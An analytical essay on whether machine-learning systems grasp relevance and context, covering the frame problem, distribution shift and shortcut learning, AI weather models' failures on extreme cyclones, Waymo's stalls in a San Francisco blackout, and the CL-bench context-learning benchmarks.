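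Language models can't simply use this solution. In their discussion of consciousness, Millière and Buckner report broad agreement that transformers lack a global workspace. Attention partly resembles one, since it lets many parts of the input compete for influence at once.

### Learning relevance from what people write

Another reply relies on the training data instead of the design. People mostly write about what matters to them. Someone writing a story about a robot, a battery and a bomb would say where the bomb was, but probably wouldn't mention that the walls stayed the same colour. A model that learns to predict billions of passages like this has to learn something about which facts people mention in which circumstances. What people leave out is also evidence about relevance, which weakens Denning and Arquilla's objection about unstated background knowledge.

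Human language may also help with a puzzle of Fodor's. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it's no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The default rule works only with a sensible vocabulary, and Fodor asked what principle excludes words like "fridgeon". A language model can do without this principle because it learns from people who almost never describe the world in terms of fridgeons, so it starts with categories that people have found useful. The philosophical question remains open, but it is less of a practical obstacle.

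It's hard to say how far this learning goes. Millière and Buckner warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. They also describe evidence that models sometimes give weight to the wrong things. Trivial changes to a problem can make performance drop sharply, and models that solve advanced mathematics problems can fail on variations of "Which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?"

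One of their examples suggests that Fodor's argument covers only part of the problem. Researchers found that language models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, which are short logical arguments, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the two conflict. A logic exercise requires the model to judge whether the conclusion follows, regardless of whether it is true, and the model goes wrong when too much of what it knows affects its answer. People, too, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. So a system must give every belief a chance to matter and also keep irrelevant beliefs from affecting the result.

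### Oka's test of 13 language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the frame problem directly. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and gives it ten facts about the city, including that a light car has broken down on the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late and mimosa is flowering in a park. A user wants to go to the library. The model must decide which facts could affect the route and which it can ignore, then recommend a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the user wants to catch a train to a museum afterwards.

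Oka ran this prompt five times on each of 13 models, counting a compressed version of one model separately. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including adaptability and the selection of relevant information, for a maximum of 60 points.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
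| Phi-3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3, compressed | 19.0 |

The other six models averaged 10 or less. All the open models were small, with fewer than four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the gap between them and the commercial models is weak evidence about open models in general. All 13 models are also old by October 2026 standards. Oka concluded that some commercial models were beginning to give substantial answers to the problem, under limited conditions.

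The results show that some models can sort a short list of facts sensibly and revise a plan, but this is weak evidence about the frame problem. The hard part for Dennett's robot is finding the bomb's significance among endless other implications, and Oka's prompt has already narrowed the city down to ten facts. Even R1D1, which checks every item in turn, could have got through those in time. The prompt also includes neither a map nor the library's location, so there is no correct route to compare with an answer, and a fluent explanation could earn many of the points.

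Another problem is that GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models', and no human graded any of them. Oka removed the models' names and acknowledges that the scores need checking against human judgement. The scores may also be imprecise, because the two versions of Phi-3 scored nine points apart on answers that Oka describes as superficially identical. A better test would hide one important fact among thousands of ordinary ones, then change the user's goal so that a different fact became important, and score the resulting action.

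### Is relevance beyond computation?

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and four colleagues made the strongest recent case against a computational solution. They start from the idea that an algorithm can only work on a well-defined problem. Real situations don't come well defined, so a living thing must first define the problem by settling what is relevant. They argue that no set of formal rules can completely capture this process, since the rules would themselves need a well-defined problem to work on. In their view, organisms, even bacteria, manage it because they have to maintain themselves, anticipate what will happen and adapt to their surroundings. They conclude that cognition is not fundamentally computational. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a similar conclusion on mathematical grounds.

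Their argument resembles Dreyfus's regress, and its weakest step is similar. An algorithm needs a well-defined input format and well-defined operations, but the situation described in the input doesn't have to be well defined. A language model's formal task is always to calculate probabilities for the next token, even when the text is a vague request from Nadia to sort out Friday. The practical problem isn't fixed beforehand, so the model may ask what she means or propose a reasonable interpretation.

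The word "completely" also matters. Even if no algorithm can reproduce everything an organism does when it makes sense of its world, one could still approximate the results closely enough to manage a diary, and perhaps to do much harder work. Showing that it couldn't would take another argument about how good the approximation can get. Jaeger and colleagues offer an account of how living things come to care about anything, which is a deeper question than whether a machine can choose the right time for a meeting.

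They could respond that a machine that learns what is relevant from human text relies on work living things have already done. Language models do seem to get much of their ability this way, but people also learn what matters from parents, colleagues and books. The difference would show up when existing human judgements gave little guidance and the system had to work out for itself that something new mattered.

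That brings the argument close to one in Millière and Buckner's survey, although the survey has no section on the frame problem. The more sophisticated sceptics they describe grant that language models do more than repeat memorised text, but claim that the models mostly succeed by interpolation, which means handling cases sufficiently similar to those in their training data, and become unreliable beyond them. Experiments can test this claim, unlike the claim that relevance can't be computed.

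## Why do models fail in situations unlike their training data?

The claim that models succeed only on cases similar to their training data is hard to test without a definition of "similar". Learning theory starts by treating a model's error as an average over a particular range of cases. That average can rise steeply when the range changes, even with the same model weights.

### Error in training and error in use

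A model's expected error under its training distribution P is the sum, over every possible case x, of P(x) × e(x), where P(x) is how often the case occurs and e(x) is the chance that the model gets it wrong. Its expected error under Q, the distribution of cases the model is used on, is the same sum with Q(x) in place of P(x).

An assistant that always puts Toronto five hours behind London is wrong for three or four weeks of the year. If the meetings in its training data are spread evenly over the year, its expected error on them is about 6% to 8%. If it is then used only for meetings in the third week of March, its error is 100%.

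In that example only the mix of cases changed, but the right answer can change too. If Ontario stopped changing its clocks, for part of the year the same two cities on the same date would have a new time difference, and more training data from before the reform would only reinforce the old answer. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls a change in which cases occur "covariate shift" and a change in the right answer "posterior drift".

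The kind of change depends on what information counts as part of the case. If the assistant's input includes the news about Ontario's clocks, the assistant faces a new case, and the answer to the old one hasn't changed. The fundraising program that wrote to a bereaved donor had no news of the bereavement, so the right letter changed while the facts in its records stayed the same.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how large the error in a new setting can get. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then sorts a new user's. Their bound applies to models that choose between two answers:

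error under Q ≤ error under P + ½·d(P, Q) + λ + 4·√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Developers can estimate the error under P by testing the model on cases that they kept out of training.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how different the two settings are for the kind of rule the model could have learned. Any two such rules disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. A difference between the settings that doesn't change how often any pair disagrees therefore adds nothing to d. Estimating d doesn't require the right answers for the new setting, since d depends only on where rules disagree.

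λ is the lowest total error, under P and Q added together, that any single rule of this kind could achieve. If one user's spam is another user's favourite newsletter, no filter suits both, so λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that in such a case nobody can hope to find a good rule for the new setting by training only on the old one.

The last term accounts for researchers having to estimate d from samples, with m cases from each setting. δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. With a million cases from each setting and v at 1,000, this term alone comes to about 0.68. An upper limit of 68% on the error is useless because tossing a coin gives an error of 50%, and large networks usually have a far higher VC dimension than 1,000. The bound is therefore more useful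 for separating the causes of failure than for predicting how often a modern network will fail. Because it only limits how large the error can be, a large divergence means that the model could fail, not that it will.

### How training picks the wrong cue

Suppose a program has to tell dogs from otters and can use two cues, the background and the animal's shape. In the training pictures, most dogs are on land and most otters are in water, so the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. Shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, because some pictures are blurred or show only part of the animal. Assume the two cues go wrong independently. Once the program is in use, people photograph their dogs at the beach and otters on riverbanks, so the background is right only 50% of the time, while shape is still right 90% of the time.

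A program that can use only one cue will do better in training with the background than with shape. A program that can use both still does best in training by following the background whenever the cues conflict. They disagree on 140 of 1,000 training pictures, and the background is right in 95 of these and shape in 45. Under this policy, shape never changes the answer. Among 1,000 pictures in use, the cues disagree on 500, and shape is right in 450 of those. The program's accuracy therefore falls from 95% to 50%, while a program that had relied on shape would have stayed at 90%.

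The bound can help little in this example. The calculation assumes that the program could learn only the background rule or the shape rule, and that there are enough samples to ignore the last term. The rules disagree on 14% of cases in training and 50% in use, so half the divergence is 0.36. The shape rule has the lower total error across training and use, 0.10 in each, so λ is 0.20.

| Rule | Error in training | Ceiling from the bound | Error in use |
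| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Both results respect the bound, but the rule with the higher ceiling is the one that does better in use.

Suppose a program learns to tell otters from dogs by the background alone, using pictures in which an animal in water is nearly always an otter. It is then given pictures in which only half the animals in water are otters and the rest are dogs. For a person, only the mix of pictures has changed, since a swimming dog is still a dog. But because the program uses only the background, the change in the mix also changes how often "otter" is the right answer for water, from nearly always to half the time.

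Adding enough pictures of swimming dogs and dry otters will fix this. Once the background indicates the right animal in less than 90% of the training set, shape becomes the better cue in training as well. Adding more pictures like the existing ones won't help, because the background will indicate the right animal in 95% of those too.

Neural networks may prefer a shortcut even when it isn't more accurate. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn the easier features as long as these are enough to classify the training examples correctly. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They note related findings in education and animal research, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. For example, a student who passes an exam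 by memorising old papers is taking a shortcut. If they are right, a tendency to take shortcuts doesn't by itself separate machines from people.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Now suppose the training pictures include just enough swimming dogs for both cues to be right 90% of the time. Because the cues score equally well, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights might settle on different ones. Both programs would score 90% on test pictures from the same source, but at the beach one would be right 50% of the time and the other 90%.

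*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. The same training data and procedure can produce any of several models that are equally accurate in testing but may behave differently in use. A larger test set from the same source won't distinguish them, because they perform equally well on that kind of data. The developer has to test on pictures where the cues conflict, which requires some idea of what the cues might be. This is hard with two cues and much harder with the thousands that a language model could pick up.

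### New combinations of familiar facts

This helps explain why models struggle with complex context. When a situation involves many connected circumstances, each fact may be common in the training data while the combination never occurs there, because so many combinations are possible.

Some models can handle new combinations of familiar parts by applying a rule for combining them, which researchers call compositional generalisation. For example, two scheduling models could be trained on the time differences between 30 cities, ignoring clock changes, with data for 200 of the 435 possible pairs. One might store 200 separate differences. The other might store each city's offset from London, at most 30 numbers, and subtract one offset from another. Both get every training pair right, but only the second can answer for a pair missing from the training data. Since the training data don't distinguish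 between the two models, the choice between them is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

Subtraction works because Toronto's offset is the same for every other city. Facts that interact are harder to combine. A doctor who has seen two drugs work safely in separate patients hasn't learned what they do together. To predict that, the doctor would need to know how each drug acts, for instance that both block the enzyme that clears them from the blood.

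So a new combination may be easy or very hard, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it is outside the training data. AlphaFold 2 did well on protein chains with no close match in its training set. Models also fail on familiar material. The life insurer's system confused cancer patients with pregnant women, though neither group is rare in medical records. In the animal example, the background rule misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 training pictures.

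### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Weather is a good test because pressure, wind, temperature and humidity affect one another, and what happens in one place soon affects its neighbours. Machine-learning models handle this well on average. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which these models beat the best physics-based models at forecasting global weather up to ten days ahead. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

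Sun and colleagues produced such events artificially by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its prediction as the next input. They trained one version on the full dataset, which covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather. For a second version, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top of the scale. It also reduced the dataset by a quarter, so they trained a third version on a set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms, to check that having less data wasn't the cause of any failure. They trained each version five times from different random weights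 and tested the results on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, was one of them. Almost all the forecasts from the two versions trained with strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, and the predicted pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals. The 20 storms together showed the same pattern. When the researchers started the version trained without strong storms from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

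Ordinary tests would not have caught the problem, since this version did about as well as the full one on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The failing version's training data also included plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. But those storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while a tropical cyclone gets it from the heat released when water condenses, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The training data covered very low pressure and the tropics separately but not together, which makes this a clear example of the failure critics describe.

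The same study contains a counterexample. The researchers trained two more versions of FourCastNet, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and the other without strong storms in the North Atlantic. A Category 5 storm in the affected ocean was again a new combination, because the model had trained on storms that strong and on storms in that ocean, but never on storms that strong in that ocean. Yet both versions forecast intensification for every storm tested in the affected ocean, and did much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. The one without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of 13 storms there. Sun and colleagues attribute this to cyclones working the same way in both oceans. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it couldn't infer how strong cyclones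 behave from weak ones.

The researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expect other learned weather models to fail to extrapolate too, because these learn in basically the same way.

Newer models forecast cyclones much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system whose average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 for the ensemble (a set of many parallel forecasts) of the European forecasting centre ECMWF. The system also forecast storm strength better than a specialised American model. Alet and colleagues say these results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events.

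DeepMind's work challenges that view, but it doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. The team trained their system partly on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which they say gets around the scarcity of data on extremes. The database is about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of general weather data. Adding examples of strong storms is a good way to improve forecasts of such storms, but it doesn't show how well the system would forecast a storm stronger than any of those examples.

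*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) independently compared recent models. For about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, a model called FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds. It was trained first on ERA5, where cyclone winds are too weak, and then on more realistic data, yet its storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength.

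Learned weather models can also do poorly on storms with unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an older learned model, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024, but not the rare paths with a sudden turn. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that learned models also do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking weather. Physics-based models have an advantage in such cases because the equations of motion hold for a record storm as well as for an ordinary one.

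### What counts as new for a language model?

Sun and colleagues' experiment would be very hard to repeat on a leading language model. Training one version of FourCastNet took about a week on four chips, so the researchers could do it 25 times. Pre-training a leading language model even once takes far more computing, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training text.

Even full access to the training data wouldn't settle whether a problem is unlike those a model was trained on. A new puzzle may have the same structure as a thousand older ones, so a model's success could be interpolation, while a failure could be due to confusing wording. Millière and Buckner describe drops in performance after trivial changes to a problem. These drops are good evidence that a model was relying on a cue that the change disturbed, but they don't show that the changed problem lay outside the training distribution.

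The sceptic's claim can only be tested if somebody defines similarity before seeing the results, which is hard to do fairly. For example, FourCastNet forecast a Category 5 storm in an ocean where it had no examples of one. The location was new but the physics was not, so whether the model was interpolating depends on which of the two is used to define similarity.

Small models trained on artificial data, such as the Othello network, allow cleaner tests because researchers know exactly what was in the training set. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the network's moves still fitted the boards researchers had altered, even those outside its training distribution. This is evidence that a transformer trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can go beyond its training examples. But it comes from one board game with fixed rules, so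 we can infer little from it about how often a large model does the same when handling an inbox.

### Does learning find only correlations?

Richens and Everitt's main result concerns what any system needs to know to cope with change. A doctor who has noticed that infected patients usually have a fever can use temperature to screen for infection. This stops working on a ward where every patient has had a fever-reducing drug. If the doctor knows only that fever and infection go together, they will send infected patients home. A doctor who knows that infection causes fever, and that the drug lowers the fever without treating the infection, will give a normal temperature less weight.

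In the formal version, an agent observes part of an environment made up of variables that affect one another, makes one decision and receives a payoff. A shift is an outside change to a variable, such as fixing its value or reversing it, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent is told what the shift is but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best possible expected payoff minus the expected payoff it achieves.

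Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any such shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal network behind the payoff, including the strength of each influence. The exceptions are environments with very finely tuned parameters. If the agent's regret is small rather than zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

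The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches its guess. Suppose the agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient's fever will be gone by morning, and a certain drug clears fever in 80% of patients. If everyone gets the drug, the best guess is "gone". Now suppose that, with probability q, another intervention keeps the patient's fever up for certain, and otherwise the patient gets the drug. The chance that the fever will be gone is then 0.8 × (1 − q), which drops below one half when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch its guess at 0.375 can calculate that the drug works in 80% of patients, without looking inside the agent. By repeating this with other mixtures of interventions, the observer can recover the rest of the network.

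This supports part of what critics say about machine learning, since a system that had learned only correlations could not cope with every shift of this kind. But the theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it gives no reason to think that a learned system can't acquire causal knowledge. If a learned system proved robust to a wide enough range of shifts, that would show it had acquired some.

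Whether a model can learn causal knowledge from training depends on the data. Records in which X and Y rise and fall together are generally compatible with either one causing the other, and more such records won't settle which does. Experiments can settle it, and so can extra assumptions about how the data arose. An agent that acts and observes the results is running a kind of experiment. A language model's training text includes reports of other people's experiments and many explanations of what causes what, so the model has more than correlations to learn from, though it may not learn to use all of it. Richens and Everitt note that researchers still disagree about whether large models' good scores on causal reasoning tests reflect real causal reasoning.

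The theorem also has limits. It requires an agent to be robust to interference with every variable in the environment, which probably no person or machine achieves. Richens and Everitt do expect an agent with narrower robustness to have learned part of the network. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the thing being judged, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, so it doesn't apply to an assistant whose emails affect what Tomas does next. It also doesn't cover changes that add a new variable to the environment.

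A model can forecast well within the range of its training data without reproducing the underlying physics. Near the centre of a cyclone, the winds and pressures in FourCastNet's forecasts didn't satisfy a balance of forces found in real cyclones, even in the version that was trained on all the storms and forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. In the more recent models that Chalumeau and colleagues tested, wind and pressure did vary together realistically after the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to make storms too weak.

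### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

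According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had already designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a car would occasionally request confirmation before crossing. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, and the delayed replies left cars standing in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

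Delays can grow suddenly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose that 20 people answer requests and each handles two a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. Each car still faces a familiar dark signal and makes a reasonable decision to ask for help. That decision becomes harmful because so many other cars are doing the same thing, which no single car can observe from the junction.

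The power cut is therefore a good example of interconnected context but weak evidence of a limit on machine learning. People designed the confirmation procedure, and human drivers who all had to phone the office would have got stuck in the same way. The company responsible wrote the account and didn't report how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so the 7,000 successful crossings can't be compared with the number of failures.

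Waymo paused the service and had cars pull over and return to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service was running normally again by Sunday evening. Two days later, Waymo announced a fleet-wide update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This update adds a missing fact to the supplied context. Waymo also said that it was revising the confirmation procedure to suit the fleet's current size.

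A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, pointed out that some of the stalled taxis were also blocking one another. Freeing them could mean moving particular cars in a particular order, which may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Giving the cars information about the power cut should reduce how often they request help, but it doesn't determine which of two cars blocking each other should move first.

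## Do models use the context they are given?

Telling Waymo's cars about a power cut helps only if their software uses that information well. Similarly, a language model can receive every fact it needs and still give the wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers use benchmarks that include all the information a task requires in the input.

### Two tests that supply every fact

For CL-bench, a February 2026 benchmark, Dou and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. The contexts had to contain knowledge that models had not picked up in training, so the experts invented some of it, such as the law of a fictional country with its own precedents. They also altered real material and used obscure or very recent sources. The best model solved 23.7% of the tasks, while a model given only the questions, without the contexts, solved fewer than 1%.

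One context is a manual for controlling delivery drones. A user wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but the plan it offered left out the airspace request the manual requires and never filled in the drone's number or destination. It met two of the task's four criteria.

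Two groups of legal tasks in CL-bench come close to what critics mean by context. In one, the model has to find and apply explicit provisions, and every model solved more than 29% of these tasks. In the other, the model has to give legal advice by identifying the relevant parties, weighing the evidence and reaching a judgement, and models did much worse. The two groups use different material, so the need for judgement may not be the only reason for the gap. The lowest scores, averaging 11.8%, came from tasks where the model had to find the pattern behind a set of data or work within a simulated environment.

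In April 2026 the same team published a companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which uses everyday material such as group chats, personal notes, bank statements and workout logs. Each of its 405 tasks has its own context. The team tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a preview of Hy3, a model from Tencent, which helped to develop the benchmark. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of the tasks, and the average across the ten models was 13.8%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%.

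Machine Heart's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, an undated news summary, gives a slightly higher score of 22.2% for GPT-5.5 and an average of 14.5% for twelve models. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. All the models named here are old by October 2026 standards, and newer ones may do much better. But on CL-bench, GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than the older GPT-5.1.

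### Facts that models read and misunderstand

Both benchmarks sort failed answers by type. A model has "ignored" context if a necessary fact or constraint never appears in its answer. It has "misused" context if it discusses the material but misreads part of it or fails to combine several parts correctly. One answer can contain both errors, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest figure among the ten models tested on each benchmark.

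| | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average criteria per task | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Average length in tokens | 10,400 | 19,400 |
| Best score | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Average score | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Failures with ignored context | 55–66% | 35–45% |
| Failures with misused context | 60–66% | 76–84% |
| Failures with format errors | 33–46% | 11–16% |

On the everyday tasks, then, models misunderstood facts about twice as often as they left them out. But the kind of task makes a large difference even when the model stays the same. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking was tested on both benchmarks, and the share of its failures that involved ignored context was 66% on CL-bench and 39% on CL-bench Life. The share that involved misused context rose from 60% to 83%. The results therefore don't show that newer models have learned to read everything and now only need to learn to interpret it.

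These categories describe answers and can't show what happened inside the model. If Nadia's assistant never mentions the entry about Leo, the answer counts as ignored context, whether the assistant missed the entry or processed it and wrongly treated it as irrelevant.

One task in CL-bench Life shows why everyday material is hard to interpret. In a long group chat, friends plan a "fancy" book club dinner for November. The model has to work out the final date and venue, who is likely to come, whether the plan meets members' stated wishes, and who led and settled the arrangements. The date and venue change during the conversation, members' constraints conflict, and information about who is coming is scattered across the chat.

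Suppose a member called Priya writes early on that she can come any evening except the 14th. Nobody has proposed that date yet, so her message isn't an objection. Forty messages later, the group moves the dinner to the 14th, so she probably can't come. If she later writes "sorted a babysitter, see you there", she is coming after all. Each message is easy to understand, and a search for Priya's name would find all of hers. The guest list is still hard to work out because the effect of her first message depends on two later ones.

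The team found that models made four recurring errors when reading group chats and meeting transcripts. They attributed statements to the wrong person, failed to recognise that two names belonged to the same person, relied on information that someone had since corrected, or misjudged who held authority or responsibility. Misjudging roles was the most common error, and relying on outdated information was among the less common. In the book club, a model that confuses roles might credit the dinner to whoever first suggested it instead of the person who made the decisions.

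Gemini 3.1 Pro made this kind of mistake with the work messages of three women who run a recipe and gardening website. Brenda posts readers' questions, Alice answers those she can, and Clara deals with the rest. The model traced this process correctly, found two questions that nobody had resolved, and explained why. But it put Alice at the top of the hierarchy because she had announced the procedure for handling questions. According to the grading criteria, Clara is the main authority, and one piece of evidence is that she replied "Delete it" when Brenda asked about removing an abusive comment.

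This example is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it first appears. The task asked for "assumed job titles", which suggests that the messages don't give the real ones. Someone new to the team might also think that the person setting the procedure was in charge. The model's answer failed another criterion by dating a backlog of questions to 5–8 February instead of 5–10 February.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a clearer failure of judgement when given about 500 messages that a landlord and his tenants exchanged over roughly three years. The task was to find times when he promised repairs and didn't follow through, and to describe how trust changed. The best example was a washing machine that he declared fixed on 12 April 2025 but that was leaking eight days later. The model missed it and relied on more distant events. It concluded that the tenants no longer trusted his promises about maintenance,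 although they had looked for homes for their friends through him and let him into the flat when they were out. It mentioned the presents they gave him, but gave too little weight to this and other evidence against its conclusion.

Despite all these errors, the ten models did best on group conversations and meeting transcripts, with an average score of 21.9%, the highest of the nine kinds of material. They did worst on people's records of their own exercise, health or learning, averaging 6.5%. In one such task, the model compares workout logs from before and after an injury to decide which muscle groups the injury affected most, and whether the person is still recovering or has stopped making progress. No single entry gives the answer. The team suggests that conversations are easier because training data contain many of them, while raw logs offer few clues about what matters. That fits what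 is known about unfamiliar cases, but the team didn't test the explanation by changing the training data.

### Is the input simply too long?

Input length may not explain the poor results, since most of these contexts are short compared with what current models can take in. The average in CL-bench Life is 19,400 tokens, while some context windows hold more than a million. Several models did worse as the context got longer when they answered directly, but the pattern was not consistent when they generated intermediate reasoning steps first. GPT-5.4 got its best score, 23.1%, on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, and Qwen 3.5 Plus also did best on the longest ones.

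This doesn't quite show that length is harmless, because the longest contexts also contain different kinds of material. Chats, notes and revision histories in this benchmark never exceed about 35,000 tokens, so every longer context is a log or some other record of behaviour. Some of these are game logs, on which most models did relatively well. A model may therefore score well on long contexts because the tasks suit it, even if length itself does some harm.

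On CL-bench, Dou and colleagues found that models did worse with longer inputs whether they reasoned a little or a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most, by more than 20% between the shortest inputs and those they describe as longer than 120,000 tokens. This result is hard to interpret because their summary of the benchmark gives a maximum input of 65,000 tokens. Here too, length may not be the only thing that changes, since a longer manual probably contains more rules and would be harder to use correctly even for a model that could keep track of the whole text.

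A fairer test of length keeps the problem the same and adds irrelevant text. *Reasoning Shift* found that such text shortened a model's reasoning, and *LOCA-bench* also found that longer inputs did harm. On the everyday tasks in CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4's score rose from about 15% with little reasoning to about 22% at its highest setting, although each further increase in reasoning helped less. If irrelevant text makes a model stop reasoning early, it could therefore lower the score even when the model finds all the relevant facts.

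Attention suggests another way in which clutter could do harm. Since softmax makes the weights add up to 1, every extra item takes a share, even if it is a poor match. Suppose the relevant item scores 5 and there are n irrelevant items that each score 0. The weight on the relevant item is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n) ≈ 148.4 / (148.4 + n)

With 100 irrelevant items, the relevant item's weight is 0.60. With 1,000 it falls to 0.13, and with 100,000 to about 0.0015. Most of the update would then come from irrelevant text, although the relevant item's score hasn't changed. This effect is called attention dilution.

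Training can prevent this dilution by widening the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant items. If the relevant item scored 7.3 instead of 5, it would again have a weight of 0.60 among 1,000 irrelevant items. Each tenfold increase in irrelevant items requires only about 2.3 more points, so a score of about 14.2 would be enough for a million. Some attention operations in each layer can also specialise in finding particular kinds of information. The calculation therefore shows how longer text can weaken attention to the relevant item, but it doesn't set a limit on how much text a model can handle.

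Clutter that resembles the right answer causes a different problem. Suppose the book club's final date scores 5 and an abandoned date scores 4. If nothing else competes, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling both scores raises the final date's weight to 0.88, but if the abandoned date had the higher score, doubling would make the error worse. Sharper attention helps only when the model already scores the right message higher, and identifying that message may require understanding the whole conversation. A short chat with three conflicting dates can therefore be harder than a long document that gives only one. This may be partly why length alone explains so little about the results on CL-bench Life.

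### Is the grading too strict?

A model solves a task in either benchmark only if its answer meets every criterion, so an answer that meets 12 out of 13 fails. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 solves 19% of the tasks in CL-bench Life. It would solve about 77% if meeting about 60% of the criteria were enough.

Tasks have 13.2 criteria on average. If a model met each one 88% of the time, and its successes were independent, its chance of meeting all of them would be 0.88 to the power of 13.2, or about 18.5%, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. A score below 20% is therefore compatible with a model that meets most of the criteria, and it doesn't mean that four out of five answers are useless.

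But GPT-5.4's mistakes cluster in some tasks, so scattered small mistakes can't explain the whole result. A model that independently met each of 13 criteria 88% of the time would meet at least eight of them on more than 99% of tasks. GPT-5.4 met at least about 60% of the criteria on only 77% of tasks, so on nearly a quarter of them its answer missed a large part of what the criteria required. This clustering would happen if a wrong idea early in an answer led to several others. For example, misjudging who runs a team can affect the hierarchy, the explanation of how the team handles questions and the account of why some go unanswered.

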